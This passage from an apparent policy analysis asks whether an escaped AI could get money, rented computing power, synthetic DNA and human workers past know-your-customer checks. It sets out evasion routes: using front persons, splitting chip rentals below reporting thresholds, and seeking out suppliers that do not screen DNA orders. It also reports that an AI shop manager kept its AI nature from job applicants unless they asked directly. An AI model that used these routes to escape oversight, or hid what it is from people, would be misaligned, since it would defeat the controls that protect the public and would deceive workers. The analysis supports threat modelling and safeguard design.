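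This ranking shows that present checks are often poor, but it also suggests that they could work fairly well. Several countries that regulate their agents had near-perfect records, and some of them are small islands, so good enforcement can't be very expensive. Reminding agents of FATF's penalties had no clear effect on how many waived identification. But when the email to American agents mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the share offering an anonymous company fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. The agents evidently paid more attention to an authority that could audit them.

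The barrier may be higher than an average of 12 approaches suggests, because that figure leaves out the risk of exposure. A few agents threatened to report the researchers to the police, but the experiment did not measure how often a real customer would get into trouble that way. About 8.4 per cent of the international approaches led to an offer without identification. If one agent in a thousand raised an alarm that exposed the customer, to use an invented figure, the customer would have a 99 per cent chance of finding a willing agent first. If one in twelve did, the chance would be about even.

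When the researchers later sent a harmless question to the agents who had never replied, more than 90 per cent ignored that too, so silence did not usually mean that an agent had spotted a suspicious customer.

Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment a decade later, in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws, and the results were no better. They found that a customer would need about 10 approaches, compared with 11 in the first experiment (an average that includes American agents). The two groups of agents were not the same, so the small decline may mean nothing, but it gives little sign of improvement. FATF's president complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "basic tick-box approach", checking that forms were complete without considering the real risks.

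In the original experiment, the researchers asked for offers but never bought a company. Some agents might have demanded documents before completing a sale. A company is also of limited use until a bank will deal with it.

### Banks treat most customers alike

Findley, Nielson and Sharman then tested the banks. They set up a dozen real companies, some in places associated with corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and emailed about 5,000 banks asking to open accounts. They also varied the amount of business they claimed for each company, from $500,000 to $30 million.

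*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks barely distinguished between risky and innocuous companies. The abstract of the replication data calls banks "moderately responsive" to risk, but the effects were small. The amount of money on offer made no difference. The researchers attribute this to organisational scripts, standard procedures that staff apply to every customer in much the same way.

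Such scripts would both hinder and help an AI. A clerk who follows one won't be tempted by a rich customer, so an AI could not easily get an account by promising the bank more business. But the clerk may also not notice that a customer is strange, as long as each document is in order.

The procedure also has a gap that a front person could use. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article from a network of investigative journalists, reports that about a third of the replies asking for identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's. Any representative's passport might have been enough. However, the researchers measured only how banks answered an email, as they had with the company sellers. An account that a bank agrees to open still has to pass any later checks, including transaction monitoring.

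### How much criminal money the system stops

The usual estimates suggest that criminals lose very little money to identity checks and monitoring, a sign that these controls don't work well. Judge and Kashyap cite a 2011 United Nations estimate that authorities capture 0.2 per cent of illicit money, and a 2016 estimate of 1.1 per cent from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Ronald Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 per cent.

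Later European figures are higher but still small. Paulic's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* quotes a 2023 Europol report that put seizures at between 2.2 and 4.4 per cent of organised crime's revenue. Europol got this range by dividing the same seizures, worth roughly €4 billion, by two guesses at the revenue, €188 billion and €92 billion. It thought even the larger guess was too low, so the true share was probably below 2 per cent. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports that European justice ministers were still discussing a rate below 2 per cent when they met in January 2026.

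Nobody knows with any confidence how much money is laundered, because criminals hide it. In *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?*, Ferwerda (2023) reports that Peter Reuter, a leading scholar of the subject, argues that no available method produces credible totals. Reuter criticises one influential model for relying on a survey of fraud experts to which only 10 per cent replied. He also thinks the total is the wrong thing to measure, since anti-laundering rules exist to reduce crimes such as terrorism and corruption. Ferwerda defends further attempts but accepts that current estimates can at best show whether the total is in the millions or the billions.

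A low seizure rate could also hide a deterrent effect. Ferwerda imagines a police officer who stands on a street corner for 40 years and never catches a criminal. The officer may have been useless, or may have frightened every criminal away. Seizure figures likewise leave out fraudsters who never tried to open an account because the bank would have asked for a passport.

Judge and Kashyap find better evidence that the system helps investigators. In a survey of staff at six American law enforcement agencies, 72 per cent of respondents had used reports from banks and other businesses in their existing investigations. In more than 83 per cent of the criminal cases that the tax authority's investigators recommended for prosecution over three years, the main subject had a related report on file. Investigators clearly find the reports useful once they have a suspect, though this doesn't show that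 the reports were decisive.

There is therefore stronger evidence that the rules help the police follow money than that they keep criminals from getting it. An AI that stole money would probably keep most of it if it fared as organised crime does. It would be in more danger if investigators were already looking for it, because they could search years of bank records for its accounts.

An AI might also avoid banks. Judge and Kashyap describe how closer scrutiny of banks pushed illicit money towards less strictly supervised businesses, such as money transfer firms. The US Treasury said in 2013 that its rules covered cryptocurrency, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years. An AI could hold a fortune in cryptocurrency without a bank, though most landlords and builders would still want ordinary money.

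### North Korea's remote workers

An AI that tried to pass an identity check alone might fail. *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute, included a simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check. Every model failed it, which suggested that such systems would struggle to use ordinary banks "without human enablers". However, the tested models are now old, and the institute expected later ones to do much better.

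North Korea's government already relies on human helpers to place its IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under other people's names, and it takes much of the workers' pay. Sanctions make it illegal for the companies to hire these workers knowingly. Like an AI, the workers can do the job from a distance but can't get hired or paid as themselves.

Christina Chapman of Arizona was one of the Americans who helped them. According to the US Justice Department, Chapman's scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at home and received wages on the workers' behalf. FBI agents found more than 90 of the laptops when they searched the house in October 2023, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

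The scheme lasted about three years, so it earned a little under $6 million a year. An AI would need almost 90 schemes that size to cover the $500 million a year that a workforce of 5,000 might cost.

Other helpers were paid much less. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from five people whose schemes had affected more than 136 American companies and earned North Korea more than $2.2 million. Three were Americans who had lent their identities to workers they knew were abroad. One, then a serving soldier, received at least $51,000, while the other two got about $3,500 and $4,500. Some people will evidently lend their identities to strangers for a few thousand dollars, although these cases don't show how many others refused.

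Employers can miss such a worker even after careful checks. KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in computer security, interviewed one four times by video and checked his background before hiring him in 2024. It discovered the fraud through his behaviour, after its software detected malware on the laptop it had sent him.

We know about these schemes because investigators found them, so they may be the clumsier ones. North Korea has advantages that a newly escaped AI would lack, including territory where the FBI can't arrest anyone and officials who can run an operation for years. But its workers have to sleep, and each can do only so many jobs.

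Banks have long dealt with a simpler kind of front person, the money mule, who lets someone else move money through their account. Some mules know the money comes from crime, while others think they have found an easy job processing payments. A mule can pass an identity check honestly, and may have opened the account years before meeting a criminal. The bank is most likely to notice a mule by how the money moves, for example when a student who usually spends $800 a month receives $40,000 and sends it abroad the same day.

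### The retreat from ownership registers in the United States

To help reveal who is behind front companies, Congress passed a law in 2021 that told the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to build a database of beneficial owners. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report to it. But in March 2025, soon after most of them were due to start reporting, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Its new rule required only foreign companies registered to do business there to report, and even they did not have to name American owners.

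The exemption covers the kind of companies that American agents were so willing to sell without identification. Banks still had a separate duty to ask corporate customers who owned them, but the exemption left banks with no federal record to check most of the answers against.

A register also needs someone to verify what people write in it. In Britain's register, Findley and colleagues found an owner named Jesus Christ who gave his country of residence as "Heaven". Britain began requiring identity checks for directors and controlling owners in November 2025. These checks should remove invented owners, but a front person with a genuine passport can still pass them.

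### What stricter checks would cost

Complying with the present financial crime rules already cost $274 billion worldwide in 2022, according to an industry survey cited by Judge and Kashyap. That year, American banks and other businesses filed 3.6 million reports of suspicious activity, up from about 60,000 in 1996. The increase may mean that they found more crime, or that they reported doubtful cases to protect themselves from blame. Judge and Kashyap can't tell which from the data, but they mention limited evidence that the volume of reports has become counterproductive.

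Much of the burden of stricter checks would fall on honest customers, because almost all customers are honest. Suppose ten million people apply for accounts and 100 of them are fronts for an AI. A check that catches 90 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would stop 90 fronts and about 100,000 honest people. Only about one flagged applicant in 1,100 would be a front. These numbers are invented, but any check for something very rare has this problem unless it wrongly flags almost no one.

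A bank could investigate all 100,000 people, which would be slow and costly, or turn them away. Those it turned away would tend to be people and groups that look unusual on paper, such as migrants, people without a fixed address and small charities that send money to war zones. Without a bank account, it is hard to rent a home or receive wages.

Closer monitoring also means less privacy. Congress has not raised the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions since 1970, so inflation has pushed far more ordinary transactions over it. The records can also leak. In 2020, reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, most of them confidential reports that banks had filed about their customers.

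Judge and Kashyap call this a "trilemma" between effective controls, civil liberties and access to banking. They think the current system wastes so much effort that the United States can still get more of one without giving up another. The experiments with banks and agents support this view. Auditing the agents who ask for no documents would burden honest customers much less than asking every bank customer for more documents.

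### When a real person stands in front

An identity check can show that a passport is genuine and belongs to the person who presents it. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, point out that a bank also has to find out whether that person is the real owner or a stand-in, which is much harder. No document proves that a person isn't acting for someone else, but the bank can ask where the money came from and what the company does, and see whether the answers make sense.

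Even truthful answers to an identity check might not reveal that an AI controls a company. The rules define a beneficial owner as a human being, so the question of who ultimately controls a company has no correct answer if an AI does. A founder who openly lets an AI run her company still owns the shares and can dismiss the AI whenever she likes, so she can truthfully name herself. To learn about the AI, a bank would have to ask who makes the decisions, and by now many respectable firms might have to answer that software makes some of theirs.

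Even when the front person is hiding something, an identity check gives investigators a name and an address. It also puts the front person at risk of prison, which should make honest people refuse and dishonest ones charge more. An invented customer can disappear when the police investigate, but Chapman was a real person with the evidence, a large number of laptops, in her house.

The AI would then have to decide how many front persons to use. A few people who each handled a lot of money would attract attention, as a house that receives laptops from dozens of companies might. If the AI used many people for small amounts, any of them could confess or make a mistake. If each person had a 2 per cent chance of being exposed in a year, a figure invented for illustration, five front persons would have a 90 per cent chance of all avoiding exposure that year, while a hundred would have a 13 per cent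 chance.

Exposing one helper would not necessarily expose the others. A front person who had only dealt with a voice on the phone could not tell the police that it belonged to an AI, or name the other helpers. Investigators would have to find them by looking for payments between their accounts.

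## Whether suppliers can screen buyers of computing power and synthetic DNA

An AI with money would still have to find someone to sell it what its plan required. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and far fewer firms make DNA to order than handle money. If these suppliers could recognise a dangerous customer and refused to sell, the AI might have no other source. Computing power and synthetic DNA are therefore two of the best candidates for a chokepoint.

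A product with few manufacturers can still have many sellers. A chip may pass through a server builder, a data centre owner and a reseller before anyone rents time on it. A laboratory that buys a benchtop DNA synthesiser can make its own DNA from then on.

### Checking who rents computing power

People who need powerful chips often rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells time on the computers in its data centres. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would set this threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers but low enough to catch anyone developing one of the most capable AI models, and would adjust it over time.

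Cloud providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones. The government would need enough expertise to design the scheme with the industry and enforce it. It would also have to persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes, since a customer who fails a check in the United States can try a data centre abroad.

Egan and Heim say that their scheme would not address every risk from AI. They designed it to catch people who want to develop a powerful model without oversight. A misaligned AI that already exists and needs somewhere to run may buy much less computing power than those developers would.

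The US Commerce Department proposed a rule on 29 January 2024. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The rule would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict customers from particular countries. The department was mainly concerned about hackers. Under Secretary Alan Estevez said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that the rule "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice".

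The rule covers only foreign customers, so an AI could avoid it by using an American front person. Christina Chapman, who kept laptops in her home for North Korean workers, would have counted as a domestic customer.

The proposal's legal position has also weakened. It implements a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump has since withdrawn the AI order (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*), and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. American cloud providers must still obey export controls and sanctions, but they seem to have no general duty to find out who is renting their chips. The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that develop and use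 AI, and neither it nor British law appears to impose such a duty on cloud providers.

### A large customer and a small one

Suppose renting an advanced AI chip costs $2 to $3 an hour. Renting 10,000 chips for a year (8,760 hours) would then cost about $175 million to $263 million, while renting eight, as many as a single server often holds, would cost about $140,000 to $210,000. Prices change quickly, but the comparison would hold even if they changed a lot.

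Now suppose that cloud providers must check anyone who rents enough computing power to train a model with 10^26 operations, and that each chip does 10^15 operations a second. The large customer reaches the threshold after

10^26 / (10,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds

or just under four months. The small customer would take about 400 years. Even without a formal threshold, a provider would probably ask some questions before it committed 10,000 chips to a stranger.

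An AI trying to train a more capable successor would probably have to be a large customer. Developers usually train big models on thousands of chips in one place, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But an AI trying only to keep itself running could be a small customer. If a human-level AI needs 10^14 operations a second, as Karnofsky assumed, eight chips could run up to 80 copies, each costing roughly $1,800 to $2,600 a year. Chips rarely work at full speed, so the actual number of copies would be lower, but one or two well-paid programming jobs could cover the cost of all eight chips.

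Eighty copies of a human-level AI are not going to take over the world, but a customer could assemble 10,000 chips from 1,250 rentals of eight, each far below the threshold. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable's hidden copy runs on 2,000 chips, which would take 250 such rentals and cost $35 million to $53 million a year. Chapman's scheme, which earned a little under $6 million a year, could have paid for 220 to 320 chips.

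A provider could add up the rentals if it knew that one customer was behind all of them. It would have to check the identities of small customers to know that, but a size threshold exempts them from those checks. If the customer used several providers, none of them would know the total unless they shared their records.

Governments could remove the threshold and require checks on everyone, including students and start-ups that want only a few chips. Such checks would have much the same costs and limits as identity checks at banks, but they might be worth requiring for rentals somewhat larger than a single server.

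### What chip smuggling says about sellers

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so companies that sell the chips themselves already need to know the end user, the person or organisation that will finally use the product. Smuggling is therefore a useful test of whether sellers can identify the end user.

CNAS (2023), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, predicted that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It said the number should ideally be in the tens or hundreds, well below what one AI laboratory needs. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a tenth of China's capacity to train AI and 6 per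 cent of its capacity to run it.

CNAS estimated the figure of 140,000 chips with a statistical model that extrapolates from known cases, which is why the range is so wide. The research organisation Epoch AI instead added up the published allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025 they came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. If every allegation were true and all the chips had reached China, smuggling would account for about a fifth of the computing power China is thought to have.

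Epoch AI warns that actual smuggling could be higher or lower, partly because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Its database also leaves out attempts known to have failed, so we can't use its total to work out what proportion of smugglers careful sellers turned away. The total does suggest that refusals were too few, or too easy to get around, to keep the trade small.

American prosecutors are pursuing some of the people involved. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026, describes court records in which some of the companies appeared legitimate. In October, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Assuming an eight-chip server costs $300,000, the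 alleged scheme involved about 8,000 chips, four times as many as Sable needed.

On 8 December, prosecutors announced charges against three people in another case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers on behalf of a company called Megaspeed. The accusations have not been proven in court. If they are true, investigators can trace very large shipments, but often only after the seller has been paid.

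The comparison with an AI is imperfect because Chinese buyers already have data centres and staff to install the chips. A newly escaped AI that bought smuggled chips would have to find a building, a large electricity supply and technicians, whereas renting chips would provide all three. Smuggled chips would be more useful to an AI that already had the backing of wealthy allies or a government.

The US Commerce Department has said it will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some organisations based in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Licensing officials can compare applications that no single seller would see together. But someone still has to check that the chips stay where the buyer said they would after they arrive.

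### What DNA companies check

A DNA company can inspect the order as well as the customer. The customer sends a sequence, the list of chemical letters that make up the molecule, and the company manufactures it. So even if the customer's documents are perfect, the company may be able to tell from the sequence that something is wrong. A payment of $5,000 or a rental of eight chips reveals very little by comparison.

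*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes how many companies screen orders for synthetic DNA in two stages. Software first compares the sequence with databases of regulated pathogens. If it finds a sequence of concern, meaning one that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the company checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Staff can't refuse every match, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need sequences from dangerous pathogens.

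*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards largely agree that companies should verify every customer's identity and ask further questions of those who order a sequence of concern. Because these questions depend on which sequence is ordered, even a tiny order can trigger them. This avoids the main weakness of a size threshold for computing power.

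Screening isn't especially expensive. One estimate puts the legitimacy check at £0.95 per gene-length order. Cost is still a major reason many companies don't screen, perhaps because DNA companies compete on price and a firm that skips the checks can charge slightly less.

### How well the screening works

Screening of DNA orders has improved since 2006, when, as Mehta and Hopkins recall, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on common checks, partly to stop buyers from trying companies until they found a lax one. By 2024, most major suppliers screened orders, but smaller ones remained inconsistent.

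The best way to learn what a supplier would do is to send it an order. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a programme by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium that submits test orders to examine how suppliers check both sequences and customers. It also says that two other organisations now offer companies blinded tests of their sequence screening. A company can pass such a test and still be bad at judging customers, which is harder to test because it involves conversations between people and there are fewer agreed standards for deciding who is legitimate.

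AI may make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that screening software could miss dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned, and that it missed fewer after being updated.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four updated programs on harder cases. Two detected the redesigned sequences reliably, even in very short pieces. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues also cite a laboratory study of harmless proteins as evidence that current design tools may not be able to disguise a protein from the updated software while keeping it working.

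These results are encouraging, but some of the researchers work for DNA and screening companies, so independent tests would be valuable. The researchers did report which programs performed badly at first, though without naming the makers.

A more fundamental weakness is that the programs look for similarity to known dangers, so they would miss a harmful protein that resembled none of them, if AI could design one. In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues judged that design tools were still largely unable to do this. They also judged that software for predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does was not ready for use.

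In Yudkowsky's laboratory story, the AI orders proteins that it has invented. Today's screening might not flag them, which would leave the customer check as the only obstacle. Screening offers much better protection against an AI that tries to obtain a known pathogen.

### Which DNA rules are compulsory

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

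An approved supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence) with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers under the previous framework mostly just declared that they complied. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's institution.

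But the policy doesn't bind companies, laboratories or individuals who spend private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. One with only privately funded customers has little reason to screen anyone, and a dangerous buyer would prefer to order from it.

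Experts interviewed for *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) liked the policy but saw other gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hoped the policy would push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't close other routes to a dangerous pathogen, and that it covers only new benchtop synthesisers. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised. This requirement won't apply to the many machines already in laboratories, whose owners don't need a supplier's permission to print a sequence.

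Congress could extend screening to private buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers and check compliance through audits and test orders. The House has a similar bill, but neither has become law.

The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The manufacturers have a commercial motive as well as a public one, since a legal requirement would make their cheaper rivals pay for screening too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can favour large companies,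 which can comply more easily.

The EU may soon have a stricter law. Its proposed Biotech Act would require screening by every business that makes or sells nucleic acids there, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue. Britain's guidance from October 2024 is not legally binding. It asks suppliers to verify who is behind every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

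At the end of 2026, the rules for the two inputs compare as follows.

| | Renting computing power | Buying synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce proposed checks on foreign customers in 2024 but apparently never made them final | Compulsory for buyers with federal life sciences funding, fully from October 2027; voluntary for private sales |
| European Union | Apparently no duty to identify customers | Voluntary for now; the proposed law would cover all sellers, and Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027 |
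| United Kingdom | Apparently no duty to identify customers | Voluntary guidance |

An international standard for screening DNA orders has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country is obliged to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins say that China and India have no national screening policy, though the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke take part in the IGSC's scheme. They argue that American rules can still have a wide reach, because foreign companies want American customers. They estimate that a rule for the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. That would greatly improve ordinary safety, but an AI would look for a lax supplier among those filling the other half.

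### What one careless seller can do

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe synthetic DNA as an outstanding chokepoint. By 2030, they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Those targets are ambitious for an industry in which screening is still largely voluntary. Even if they were met, some suppliers would still fill a dangerous order, so a buyer refused by one might succeed with another.

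How much incomplete screening matters depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, that each of them has a 90 per cent chance of catching a dangerous order, and that the buyer picks suppliers at random. Each order then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent chance of being refused. If nobody reports the refusals, a buyer who tries five suppliers has a 1 − 0.72^5 = 81 per cent chance of getting the DNA from at least one. If the first report leads the police to the buyer, the first order has to succeed, and the chance falls to 28 per cent.

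The duty to report flagged orders may therefore do more good than a small increase in the number of suppliers who screen. The calculation also shows why Monrad and colleagues want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers are lax. A buyer who knew would order from one of them and avoid the other suppliers' checks.

A careless DNA seller can also do more lasting damage than a careless cloud provider. A buyer might need only one delivery, and the company can't take it back. An AI that rents computing power has to keep paying for it, so the provider gets another chance to refuse every month and can switch the machines off if it learns what they are running. The AI could keep copies elsewhere in case this happens, but each would need its own chips and source of money.

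A cloud provider has less information for screening buyers than a DNA supplier does. Eight chips running a misaligned AI may look much like eight chips running a shop's customer service. The provider could inspect what its customers run, but many of them handle medical records or trade secrets and would object. Control over computing power is probably strongest at the chip manufacturer TSMC, because no reseller could replace it if it stopped making chips. But stopping the supply of new chips wouldn't affect those already in use, and it would also hurt honest customers.

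Know-your-customer checks wouldn't stop an AI that was openly working for a respectable biotechnology company. But the DNA supplier would still look at the sequence, so it would have one more chance than the cloud provider to notice a dangerous order.

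## Whether payment can secure physical work

An AI that bought equipment would still need people to unpack it, assemble it and keep it running. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman launched to let AI agents hire people for physical jobs. An agent can search for workers, advertise a job and pay through escrow, where the site holds the money until the worker finishes.

*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two completed jobs. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was actually Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site.

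The Porto job shows that at least one person will do an unexplained errand for a stranger. The errand was easy to agree to because the worker risked little more than looking silly.

### Who is hiring

Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 listings from RentAHuman on 20 February, about two weeks after the site opened. Each account's identifier depends on how its client connects, and 99 of the listings came through programmatic channels, which are meant for software rather than a person using a web browser. Some of these accounts posted faster than a person plausibly could. One advertised 20 jobs at a median interval of 28 seconds.

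YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and got what looks like a very different result. Of these, 676 (87 per cent) labelled the client as human, 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other".

Mehta and Deshkumar looked at how a listing reached the site, while YeckehZaare counted labels that users or the platform had chosen. These labels can be badly wrong, or at least uninformative. Of the 303 February listings, 99 arrived through programmatic channels, and all 99 carried the label "human". YeckehZaare's method would have classed 300 of the 303 as human.

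We can't tell from either figure how many clients were AIs acting on their own, because a person can use a programmatic channel and a program can operate a web browser. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents, which suggests that many belong in both categories. The mix of clients may also have changed between February and May, since the programmatic share had already fallen to 24 per cent after the launch week.

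Workers on the site therefore cannot reliably tell whether they are working for an AI. Clients often learn much more about the workers. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of listings asked for proof of the worker's identity and 37 per cent asked for a photograph as evidence of the work.

Seventy-five per cent of listings with an agent or bot label called for physical action, compared with 45 per cent of those with a human label. We would expect this if agents were hiring people for jobs the agents couldn't do themselves. But the 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and many were for research fieldwork, so YeckehZaare doesn't treat the difference as confirmed.

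### Registered workers and finished jobs

According to Mehta and Deshkumar, RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. The number of registrations is a poor guide to how much work people do there. Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, recounts an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* in which a reporter contacted hundreds of users. None had received a job, although some had paid $10 a month for a verification service that promised to show them to more agents.

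The February listings had room for 12,049 workers, because a single listing can ask for hundreds of people. Very few of those places had been filled. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8 per cent in one table, but elsewhere in the paper they count 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 per cent. They also give two totals for applications, about 30,000 and 51,000, but both are at least a hundred times the number of places filled.

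By 31 May, clients had cancelled more than half of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare studied. One rival site had a single listing and another had none.

So there seem to have been more people who wanted paid work than there was work for them. The median price in February was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. Some applicants seemed willing to do dubious work. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings for account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places and people, manipulating social media, bypassing login security and abusing referral schemes. One request to open accounts in bulk drew 87 applications.

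Applying takes almost no effort, however, and an applicant can still back out after learning the details. Workers may also become more cautious if clients don't pay. One of the researchers tried working through the site by applying for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the client never accepted the application or paid. An AI that did this would save money at first, but would soon need to find people who hadn't heard that it didn't pay.

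### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market managed by Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company told Luna to set up a shop and run it profitably, and provided $100,000, a corporate card and an internet connection. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. blooloop quotes Andon Labs as saying that the shop has human staff "because Luna knew that she needed them".

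Luna advertised on the recruitment site Indeed and elsewhere, invited 20 candidates to a phone interview and offered jobs to a handful, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). Some got an offer after about three minutes. Luna told applicants it was an AI if they asked directly, but didn't always mention it otherwise. The Next Web quotes Luna's explanation that disclosing this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

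Luna's guess may have been right, but Andon Labs didn't compare advertisements that disclosed the AI with ones that didn't, so we don't know how many applicants the information would have put off. It evidently attracted some computer science students, who applied out of curiosity, but Luna rejected them because they had no retail experience.

Staff reactions also varied. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), one employee called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and the manager "a damn near non-entity". The Israeli news site ynet reported in August that other workers had described working under an AI agent as nauseating and disgusting. These are a few people's opinions, and people who dislike a boss may still be willing to work for one.

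The staff had good reason to trust that they would be paid, because Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. The company also supplied much else that a visitor to the shop wouldn't see.

| What the shop needed | What Luna did | What Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand and commissioned a mural | Signed a three-year lease |
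| Money | Spent about $15,000 on stock and made about $2,000 in sales by late April | Provided the starting fund and the corporate card |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose people | Did the shop work at first, then became the legal employer |
| Discipline | Wrote an attendance policy and recommended a dismissal | Reminded Luna of the policy, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

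Good Morning America reported that the rent was around $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the whole lease. The total was far more than Luna's starting fund, and the early sales wouldn't have covered one month's rent. By August the shop still hadn't made a profit. Without a human company backing it, Luna would have had no premises, no payroll and probably no staff.

This dependence means Andon Labs could easily stop Luna, but it doesn't want to, because watching Luna is the purpose of the experiment. A company making money from its AI manager would have a stronger reason to keep supplying the lease and the payroll. Regulators might not object either. Lichtenberg reports that a Swedish café Andon Labs runs the same way passed an inspection by the labour authorities.

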